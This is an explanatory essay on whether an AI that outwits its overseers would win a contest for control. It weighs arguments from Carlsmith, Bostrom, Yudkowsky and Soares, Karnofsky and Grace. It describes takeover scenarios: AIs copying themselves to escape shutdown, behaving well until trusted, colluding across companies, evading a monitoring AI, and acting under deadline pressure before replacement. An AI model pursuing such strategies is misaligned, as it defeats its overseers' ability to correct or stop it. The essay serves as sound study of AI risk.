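# Would an AI That Can Outwit Its Human Overseers Win a Contest with Them? The Argument and Its Assumptions

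## The argument and its five premises

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's overseer is whoever checks its work and can correct or stop it. The overseer may be a person, an institution such as a regulator, or another AI acting on people's behalf. Writers on AI risk worry about what would happen if a system and its overseers ended up in a contest, a situation in which more control for one side means less for the other. Many infer that an AI that can outwit its overseers at every turn would win.

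AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, gives the inference in about its plainest form. Humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and they would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the two species had equal numbers. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, could defeat humans for similar reasons. Nobody can say exactly how it would do this, just as an amateur who knows that the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen will win can't say which moves he will use.

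The website adds that the chess comparison works only where there are enough possible strategies to leave room for surprises. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can always draw against a genius. The website considers the real world easily complex enough, which is probably right. Even so, a struggle over control differs from a chess game in other ways, such as what each side has at the start, who is playing, and whether anyone can call the game off.

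### Five premises

For the inference to go through, five things have to be true.

1. (Gap) The AI reliably out-thinks people in the domains that decide the contest.
2. (Conversion) Its skill outweighs humanity's better starting position, that is, everything a side holds at the outset apart from skill: money, machines, legal rights, allies, physical control.
3. (Goals) It wants something that conflicts with human control and is worth fighting for.
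4. (Sides) The people it faces are unaided or divided.
5. (Finality) The contest runs to an end before anyone corrects the AI.

The Gap premise is narrower than "AI is smarter than us". Brilliance at protein chemistry does not help much in a courtroom, and in some domains there may be little room to improve on the best humans. The size of the gap can also vary. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable", since real systems could fall anywhere in between.

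The chimpanzee comparison makes Conversion look easier than it is, because humans are not only cleverer than chimpanzees but also have the guns and the buildings. With an AI, the overseers would start with those advantages, and they would own the computers it runs on. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually beat every other kind of advantage.

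The Goals premise requires more than a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but no cause for worry. The usual reason for expecting worse is that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad grants that it often does, but points out that an agent may see that power is useful and still not pursue it, or may pursue far less than would permanently disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The premise requires an AI whose other concerns do not restrain it in that way.

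The Sides premise matters because, as Carlsmith observes, a system that far outperforms the best individual workers may still fall short of the best human organisations using the best available technology, including AI that works for them. Other misaligned systems could complicate the contest further, as the first one's rivals or allies.

Finality is about what Carlsmith calls correction, in which people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it. This would be trivial if a laboratory saw its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down, but very hard if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Early failures in weak systems would also give people time to learn, though Carlsmith finds this less reassuring than it sounds. More capable systems can better predict which attempts would get them caught, so warnings may become rarer as the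 danger grows.

The premises are connected, because a big enough gap would help an AI to hide until correction came too late, to set its opponents against each other, and to earn or steal a better position than the one it started with. This is why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known defenders of the conclusion, can rest so much of their case on Gap, and why the size of the gap matters so much.

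### What "at every turn" assumes

If "at every turn" means every turn that matters, it includes each moment when the overseers might have spotted the plan, cut the power, called for help or struck a better bargain. An AI that outwits them at all of those moments has, by definition, come out ahead wherever it could have lost. Saying that it would win then adds almost nothing, just as it adds almost nothing to say that a chess player who gets the better of every decisive exchange wins the game.

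On a weaker reading, the AI is better than its overseers at most of the thinking that a contest requires. The conclusion that it would win is then a substantive claim, and it could be false, because overseers who lose an argument with the AI may still be able to switch it off. The danger is that someone will collect evidence for the weak reading, such as test scores or games won, and then draw the conclusion that only the strong reading guarantees. The main question is whether any actual system would fit the strong reading.

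In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith finds a similar shortcut in the classic writing on AI risk. Much of that writing concerns a superintelligent system with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. Suppose that such a system could take over very easily and by many different routes. This assumption implies that the system would win if it tried, and it also provides much of the argument that the system would try. The system need not fear failure, and if it has scruples about one route, it can probably find another it accepts. It then only has to prefer the world after a takeover, even slightly, to the best it could get without one.

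Without an easy win, the AI has a real decision to make. Carlsmith compares it to an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on her chance of success, what she would have to do along the way, how much she minds getting caught, and how content she is with her job. An AI with a middling chance of taking control would have to weigh similar factors. Reading "outwits" in the strong sense therefore settles much of Goals as well as Gap, without any evidence about what the AI wants.

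Carlsmith thinks it worryingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist when it arrived, and developers would probably have set some of them to work on security and oversight.

Others doubt that anything will fit even the milder label of superintelligence. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, cannot create it. If so, the strong reading won't describe anything those two companies build. The weak reading could still apply, because the systems in Carlsmith's 2021 report need only beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. A system could do that and still be mediocre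 at much else.

### Three kinds of contest

People who say that AI would out-compete humanity may be thinking of open conflict, competition in markets, or selection among AI systems. An AI could do very well in one of these without entering the others. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue of the main arguments from the research group AI Impacts, lists them separately, each with its own objections.

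Most readers picture the contest as open conflict. In this scenario, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to get their way. Outwitting matters most in this kind of contest, and all five premises apply. One objection that AI Impacts records is that the argument seems to prove too much, because corporations are also capable agents with goals of their own. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore needs to explain why corporations have not already taken control of the future from humans.

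In a market, AI systems could gain control without hostility or deception. They make better decisions than people do, so people hand over one decision after another until humans have little say in what happens. AI Impacts objects that people do not generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them at some task, and that they can make AI systems compete for their business, much as they do with companies. Trade can also make both parties richer, so a market is a contest in the relevant sense only to the extent that control, and not just income, passes from one side to the other.

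Selection requires even less. If many AI systems exist, and people copy and keep the ones that do well, traits that help a system spread will become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. AI Impacts classes this as "multi-agent dynamics", where competition can leave every party with a result that none of them would have chosen. The objection it gives is that nobody knows in which direction AI would shift the world's many competitive situations.

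Most of the five premises are specific to open conflict. In a market, the argument doesn't need Goals, because an AI can end up in control without seeking it. In selection, the relevant Gap is between one AI and another. Evidence from one kind of contest is therefore a poor guide to the others. Winning a price war doesn't show that an AI would win an open conflict, and proof that people could always shut an AI down is of little use if doing so would bankrupt them.

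### What a gap in skill predicts

Chess has an unusually exact way to talk about gaps in skill. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. With equal ratings, d is zero and E is 0.5. A lead of 400 rating points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at a lead of 400 and 100 to 1 at a lead of 800. Adding 1,000 to everybody's rating changes no predictions, because they depend only on the difference between ratings.

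An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player who scores 91 points in 100 games may have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82, drawn 18 and lost none. The difference matters a lot to an overseer, because a draw that leaves control where it was is a good result.

The formula also depends on conditions that hold in chess but not in the wider world. Both players start with the same sixteen pieces. The formula has no term for material, so it does not cover odds games, in which the stronger player gives up a piece or more before the first move. The rules of chess are also fixed. Neither player may bring in a second queen from another board, ask a friend for help or switch off the opponent. Overseers might do the equivalent of any of these, and so might a sufficiently able AI.

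Players also earn their ratings over many games against many opponents, and E is an average over a long run. Humanity has no such record against an AI, and a fight to the finish happens once. An expected score of 0.91 is good for someone who plays every weekend, but for an AI that gets one attempt, and that people will delete if it fails, it could mean a chance of nearly one in ten of losing everything. Carlsmith's employee would want to consider a risk of that size.

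So a chess rating lead, however large, measures Gap. It has no bearing on Conversion, Sides or Finality, because the rules of chess settle those before the game begins.

### Where the step sits in the case for AI risk

Carlsmith's 2021 report allows a rough estimate of how much depends on the step from outwitting to winning. It divides the case for AI risk into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a rough probability, conditional on the premises before it. Thorstad provides labels for the premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their answers beside Carlsmith's own.

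| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
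| Power-Seeking | Some systems in use do seek power in this way, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until practically all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That loss ruins most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 40% |
| All six | | about 5% | 1% |

In this argument, Possibility includes a fairly modest form of Gap, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking cover Goals, and Disempowerment covers Conversion, Sides and Finality. Carlsmith gives Disempowerment a probability of 40%, which is lower than the plain inference suggests. He assumes that misaligned AI has already done as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas, but still thinks it more likely than not that people would stop the problem short of total defeat, because the success of a bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well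 as the ability of the system that makes it.

He and the superforecasters also differ most on this premise, by a factor of eight. Replacing his 40% with their 5%, while keeping his other figures, lowers his total from about 5% to about 0.6%. Treating the premise as certain, as someone who assumed the strong reading of "outwits" might, raises his total to about 13%.

These estimates are all imprecise. Carlsmith calls his own unstable and reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The superforecasters' 1% is their direct answer to the overall question, but multiplying their six separate answers gives a figure closer to 0.2%. Their reviews did not change Carlsmith's mind much, because he found few of the written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to defer to forecasters whose record on such long-range questions is less proven.

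He has since raised his own figure. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that put the total above 10%. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy the entire future of the human species, this time without a date. He gave no new figures for the separate premises in either place, so readers cannot tell whether he came to think AI systems more likely to try to take power or more likely to succeed if they try.

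## The case that a cleverer or more numerous AI would win

People who expect an AI to win a contest with humanity usually imagine one of two scenarios. In the first, the AI thinks so much better than people that humanity's head start stops mattering. In the second, AI systems are no cleverer than people but are numerous enough to win anyway. Writers often conflate the two, but the scenarios depend on different premises, so an objection that weakens one may not weaken the other.

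### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2016; first edition 2014) starts from the fact that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. He attributes this human power to the abilities of the human brain, and infers that machines with better brains could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control.

Bostrom breaks this power down into six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on the book, lists them with the use that an AI seeking control would have for each:

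- intelligence amplification, to make itself cleverer
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and steer what people do
- hacking, to gain control of computers and what they hold
- technology research, to invent things that bring power, including military power
- economic productivity, to make money

Bostrom means these superpowers as advantages over other agents. An AI that is very good at making money doesn't have a superpower if its rivals are equally good at it. So a system with all six superpowers in a world of unaided humans could have none in a world full of comparable AI systems.

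AI systems can have very uneven skills, but one that was strong at AI research might use that ability to develop the skills it lacked, including social skills. This gives Bostrom an answer to the worry that brilliance in one domain does not help in another. The answer works only if research ability can produce the missing skills before anybody reacts.

Strategizing includes overcoming opposition, so an AI with a big enough advantage in it wins more or less by definition. This is equivalent to the strong reading of "outwits". By contrast, the other five are claims about ability that evidence could support or undermine.

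### The chapter "We'd Lose"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, devotes a chapter, *We'd Lose*, to the step from outwitting to winning. The book's website lists the questions the chapter takes up: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether the argument relies on impossible technology, and whether an AI would need a long time to get a decisive lead in technology.

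Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security website Lawfare, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would win. It could find strategies that no human can anticipate, because it would draw on science that people have not yet discovered. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".

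Comparing humans facing an AI to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army shows how much an advantage in technology is worth, but it assumes that the AI already has one. The cavalry would lose even if they were intelligent and rode skilfully, because they would face weapons they had never imagined. The modern army already has those weapons, which took an industrial economy nearly two centuries to produce. An AI would have to design its equivalents and then get somebody to make them in factories that other people own.

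AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports the book's argument that an AI could get things made because the internet already reaches deep into the physical world. The AI could get people to act for it, for instance by paying them. The book mentions an AI that asked its audience on the social network X for money to hire a server. That AI eventually held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

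Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks events have settled this question. In 2005 people asked who would be stupid enough to connect such a system to the internet or let it near a factory. The only reasonable response now, he writes, is "lol". This probably helps Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than any ingenious escape story would. If people give AI systems access to money and machinery because it is profitable, humanity loses much of its starting advantage and Conversion gets easier.

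### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans, and that not knowing how it would win is no reason to doubt this. As AI Frontiers explains, they separate "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". It is hard to predict which moves the chess engine Stockfish will play against a human, but easy to predict that it will win. They consider the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence an easy call too.

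AISafety.info, using Magnus Carlsen in place of Stockfish, argues that anyone who could reliably predict Carlsen's moves would be as good as Carlsen. An amateur should therefore not expect to predict them. Likewise, a critic who demands to know exactly how the AI would win is asking for something nobody could know if the AI really were that much better.

A small gap in knowledge can produce a large gap in games won, even if skill runs into diminishing returns. The Elo formula supports this. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of the sceptic who cites diminishing returns to play down differences in skill. A chess player called Mr Humman explains that Mr Assi, who may have played three times as many games, is not three times as likely to win, because the most important lessons come first and after that Assi may be only 10% better at any particular trick. When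 a young woman asks whether Humman would bet a lot of money on beating Assi, he is unwilling to.

Still, people find it easy to predict that Stockfish would win because chess engines have beaten humans so many times, and AI systems have no such record against humanity. The chess analogy removes one bad reason to doubt that an AI would win, but support for that prediction has to come from the comparison with apes.

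AISafety.info and Bostrom state that comparison in a sentence or two. Yudkowsky and Soares turn it into a parable, which Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. In it, each kind of living thing has a god who plays for it on a board the size of the planet. Two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The other gods can't see how. The scorpion-god notes that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The smallpox-god can kill them. The redwood-god asks where inside the animal the rocket fuel will come from, since nobody can reach orbit just by thinking.

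These objections all turn out to be wrong, though they are sensible by the standards of the game so far. The parable improves on the bare comparison because it deals directly with starting position. Early hominids began with few visible assets and acquired the rest, so an observer judging by those assets would have predicted the wrong winner.

This is only one case, though, and the hominid-god needs two million years, during which no rival species understands what is happening or tries to stop it. An AI's overseers would have read about the danger in advance. People also dispute how much of the credit belongs to individual brains and how much to accumulated culture. AISafety.info avoids part of this dispute by using "intelligence" for any trait that goes into making effective decisions, not just puzzle-solving. That makes the ape comparison easier to defend, but it also means an AI would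 need more than reasoning skill, so doing well on reasoning tests is only partial evidence that it has what humans had over chimpanzees.

### Where reviewers think the step falls short

Kraus counts this step among three questions that the book leaves unsettled, along with how hard it is to align an AI and what will happen before the first superhuman one arrives. He writes that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Kraus reads those chapters as a list of points where people could have stopped it. He suggests that more caution about warning signs might have exposed Sable's misalignment, and that tighter security at AI companies might have made it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself. He also proposes that cheap AI models continuously review what future systems remember and write. According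 to Alexander's review, Sable's developers do set a smaller AI to watch it, but Sable comes to think in different terms that let it plan what the developers had forbidden. The story also takes place in a world with no meaningful AI regulation, which Kraus considers already unrealistic.

He has a point, although a defender can say that a story only has to show one route. If Sable had failed at one obstacle, it might have tried another route. But the story can't establish how often an AI in Sable's position would succeed, and the authors' confidence depends on it succeeding nearly always.

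Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* goes further and calls this the weakest part of the case. The reviewer accepts that superhuman AI may well be coming and that nobody knows how to make it reliably share human values. But he thinks chess is a poor model of the contest. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. Because the two sides start with equal resources, a small difference in ability can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

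His sharpest criticism is that the book is inconsistent about how well cleverness can predict complex systems. To argue that nobody can train an AI to have exactly the right goals, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, where "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are." Yet their best guess is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out how DNA works and design new life forms. If some systems are too complex to predict with any amount of cleverness, living things are obvious candidates, and so are battles and elections. An AI facing such a system would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

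The authors answer part of this in the book and its online supplement. Kraus reports that they expect a superintelligence to use advanced simulations, get much more out of existing data, and spend its first experiments on building faster laboratories. They also expect it to over-engineer its designs so that they work despite its remaining uncertainties. This last reply seems the best, because an engineer does not have to predict everything about a bridge to make it stand up, though it is harder to see what a safety margin would be in an election or a war. Kraus grants that such methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make the most ambitious inventions easy, particularly for an only moderately superhuman AI.

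Alexander objects to how the gap opens. Sable becomes dangerous through a technique that Yudkowsky and Soares invented for the story, which makes it far cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. To him this feels like a deus ex machina. Most people who worry about AI imagine many competing systems improving over several years, whereas the technique takes a single AI from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a leap likely, he says, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have argued for it at more length. He has discussed it with them before and still does not understand why they believe it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises.

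The other AI systems matter because some of them might side with humanity. Kraus notes that by the time a superintelligence appears, there could be billions of competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and that many of them might want to prevent anyone from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them loyal, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and might not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale.

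There is also a dispute about how sure anyone needs to be that the AI would win. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends the book, suggests that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything that has to go right will do so, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill correctly objected that a 10% chance of ruin is not what the book argues for. A 10% risk of losing everything would be an excellent reason for alarm, but it would not justify a confident prediction that the AI would win.

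### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, does not think the danger depends on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI systems have only roughly human abilities. To set aside the question of what goals they would have, he also supposes that people, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether those systems could succeed.

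Karnofsky's answer turns on how many of them there would be. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing it would take to create a transformative AI system and then to run it. He assumes that the first such system arrives in about 2036 and can do anything that a person working remotely can do. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The rest is division:

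10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. He gives the range as 5 to 10%. The copies would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one, and the United States' active and reserve forces by more than a hundred to one.

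The population is so large because creating an AI system takes vastly more computing than using it. The result is sensitive to the inputs. It would fall to 30 million copies if each took ten times as much computing to run, and rise to 3 billion if training took ten times as much. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, which raises his figure. But an early arrival date implies that training takes relatively little computing, which lowers it, and he reports that her central assumptions would give a larger population overall. He also warns that the calculation treats a bounding exercise as a literal forecast of one system from one enormous training run.

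Karnofsky treats the 300 million copies as a starting point. They could earn money to rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on each one. Their combined economy might eventually rival the human one. He asks readers to imagine that another planet has a skilled and rapidly growing human population, about as large as Earth's, that is trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. People would be right to worry even if the population included no geniuses and could never travel to Earth.

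### How many AI workers the hardware could run

The 2022 estimate can now be compared with real machines. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A person thinking for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which implies about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks from the evaluator METR, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens for what would take a human an hour, which would mean only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, the paper estimates 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

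Those workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. The figure is close to an older guess by the researcher Tom Davidson, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, that 3 million copies of GPT-5 would run in parallel.

Li found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the number of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) the world's AI chips could run at once had grown by that factor. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, dates the rise to the year up to the second quarter of 2026. It adds that in a check on one real model, the newest chips managed only about half of the calculated output. If OpenAI's hardware grew at the same rate as the world total, Epoch AI's 7 million would since have become about 32 million. That is a crude extrapolation, because newer models may need more or less computing than GPT-5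 did.

The latest estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. It multiplies that number by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at any one time, running the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so Li and Bye equate this to 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

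| Estimate | Hardware counted | Equivalent in human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Computing used to train the first human-level system, around 2036 | About 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | About 7 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, top models | AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, cheaper models | The same chips | About 8 billion |

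Karnofsky's 300 million falls well inside Li and Bye's range for the top models, and about nine years early. But the two numbers measure slightly different things. Li and Bye count working hours and caution that the quality of the work varies, whereas Karnofsky assumed a system that could do everything a remote worker does. He also counted copies of a single system held by one developer. Li and Bye count chips that will belong to many companies, which will run different models on them for many customers with different aims. This second difference matters more to who would win a contest.

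The number of AI systems may overstate their strength. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell considers what would happen if AI companies had millions of virtual researchers. He argues that progress might still hit a ceiling, set by how well anyone can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. The same limit would apply to millions of AI systems trying to organise a revolt.

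### Shutdown, warning signs and rival AIs

Karnofsky concedes in his 2022 essay that people's ability to switch AI systems off would make things harder for those systems, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He expects that businesses would already have put AI to work throughout the economy because it was profitable, and that such a large population of AI systems would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown. It could then build up resources until it was ready. Keeping the number of AI systems low would not remove the problem either, because any one system that got access to enough of the world's many computers could multiply with little competition.

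He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could "nip it in the bud". He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which discontented people mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then act in large numbers at once when they see a real chance of success. A government that judged the danger by the amount of open fighting would feel safe until quite late. AI systems with hostile goals might likewise behave well nearly all the time, and a few incidents would not persuade the world to give up something so useful.

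A third objection is that if lots of companies and governments have AI, none of them should be able to overpower the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new weapons. But he thinks it fails if the AI systems have goals of their own and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI against the total strength of humanity.

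The whole reply depends on that "if". People who rely on a balance of power doubt that AI systems from rival developers would work together, and Karnofsky assumes that they would. He suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Systems that wanted different things would also face the harder tasks of agreeing on who got what, trusting one another to keep the bargain, and being confident that none of them would tell the humans.

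By 2025 Karnofsky was giving this difficulty much more weight. That July he recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He had by then joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, which readers may want to bear in mind. Wiblin asked him whether a superintelligence could easily overpower humanity. Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination, such as getting AI systems at different companies to act together. He thought people would be in serious trouble if nearly all the systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if the systems were far more capable than humans.

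Karnofsky thinks that while AI is still at about human level, people might be able to make a takeover "really hard or basically impossible" and use the time to get useful work out of it. A hostile AI's best course might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Wiblin pointed out that waiting too long is risky for the AI, because developers keep replacing their models and its successor may not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could put the AI under a deadline, and he wants people to add to the pressure by making progress on alignment.

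In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky also sees the large population of AI copies as a reason for hope, because a few months of human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work on making later systems safe. Whether the copies do that work or fight humanity, as in the original 2022 calculation, depends on Goals, the premise that the calculation left out. Karnofsky now gives humanity roughly even odds of a good outcome even if it goes on being reckless, though he thinks it is taking far more risk than it should.

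### What each argument needs

In the argument from better thinking, one AI can win without help from other systems if it is far ahead of everybody, including those systems. The gap must be very large, in skills with enough headroom (room to be better than the best humans), and it must open before rivals catch up or overseers react. With only a moderate lead, the AI would have to gamble, and Alexander objects that the story of Sable assumes away the period when the lead is moderate.

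The argument from numbers doesn't require AIs to be cleverer than people, so it is harder to dismiss by doubting superintelligence. It depends instead on the Sides assumption. Several hundred million AI workers of ordinary human ability would be formidable if they all wanted the same thing, but much less so if they worked for competing firms and would report one another.

Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two. According to AI Frontiers, they think even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could think faster, work around the clock and make many copies of itself that shared a goal. Humans take about 20 years to produce one more adult. Copying looks like an easy way to get the unity that Karnofsky had to assume, since identical copies start out with identical goals, though their goals may later diverge. Understanding AI notes that people can already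 change a model's behavior through instructions or further training, and expects that they will be able to make some copies of a rogue system defend against it.

The two arguments are also hard to combine. If hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems come first, a later superintelligence would have to be far better than both those systems and people to have superpowers in Bostrom's sense. If a superintelligence arrives suddenly, before there are many other capable systems, its only allies will be its own copies. A defender can reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the earlier systems would side with the superintelligence. Both arguments then depend on whether AI systems from different companies, doing different jobs for different people, would act together against humans.

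## The case that intelligence is only one source of power

AI systems can win a contest with people only if their thinking gives them control over the world, whether they out-think people or merely outnumber them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that thinking turns into control as readily as the comparison with apes suggests. Most of her 2022 objections concern Conversion, the premise that skill outweighs a worse starting position, though a few also concern how large the gap in skill would be.

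### Where human power comes from

Grace thinks the comparison with apes gets the history of human power wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of what Bob enjoys probably came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob's society also coordinates far better. Alice might see an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging.

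*Concept 3*, a research outline from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, supports her main point. It describes a growing recognition that humans came to dominate the Earth by creating and passing on useful innovations, such as norms, institutions and technical know-how, rather than through individual intelligence.

If that is right, an AI that only matched a human's intelligence would start with almost nothing. Grace sums up what human-level intelligence achieves without culture as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". To have the influence of a modern genius, the AI would also need what the genius gets from society. Part of this is information, and a lot of that is on the internet. But people also learn by copying one another's habits, and a factory reflects decisions that its builders never wrote down.

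She then concedes that AI systems would probably beat people easily at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they might be even better placed to compete than the simple story about individual brains implies. An AI built today doesn't have Alice's problem, which was that she lived before there was much knowledge to inherit.

An AI might not even need the knowledge that humans have accumulated. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to an argument by Chollet, an AI researcher, that human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation. Yudkowsky uses the example of the board game Go, where human masters learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger players. Even the most talented person could not reinvent all that alone and beat a professional. By playing only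 against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play far better than any human.

This is good evidence that a machine can overtake accumulated culture in some fields. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could find out at once whether it had won. A system trying to reinvent medicine that way would have to test its treatments on patients. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should suppose a sharp distinction between Go and reasoning in general. One reason is that some subjects depend on slow trials in the real world.

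His better reply to the claim that intelligence only works as part of a larger system is that the same is true of chimpanzees, yet humans still became much smarter than them. Something about human brains made culture possible in the first place. Grace suggests that some of the crucial differences between human and chimpanzee brains may have helped with communication. If so, the leap from ape to human may have come from crossing a threshold in communication, and a brain slightly better than a human one would not necessarily produce another leap.

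### One mind against a whole society

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. Grace points out that the arrival of the famously clever scientist John von Neumann did not drastically shorten the work. She therefore thinks that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to produce even better weapons by itself is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand", because that work takes a society. Someone twice as clever as everybody else can buy a bigger share of the technology that everyone uses, but does not get technology that is twice as good.

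This applies best to work that needs many people and many hours. Other work depends on the ability of the best individual, as she acknowledges in a note. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, even by working together. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best human, yet it would have surpassed all of humanity.

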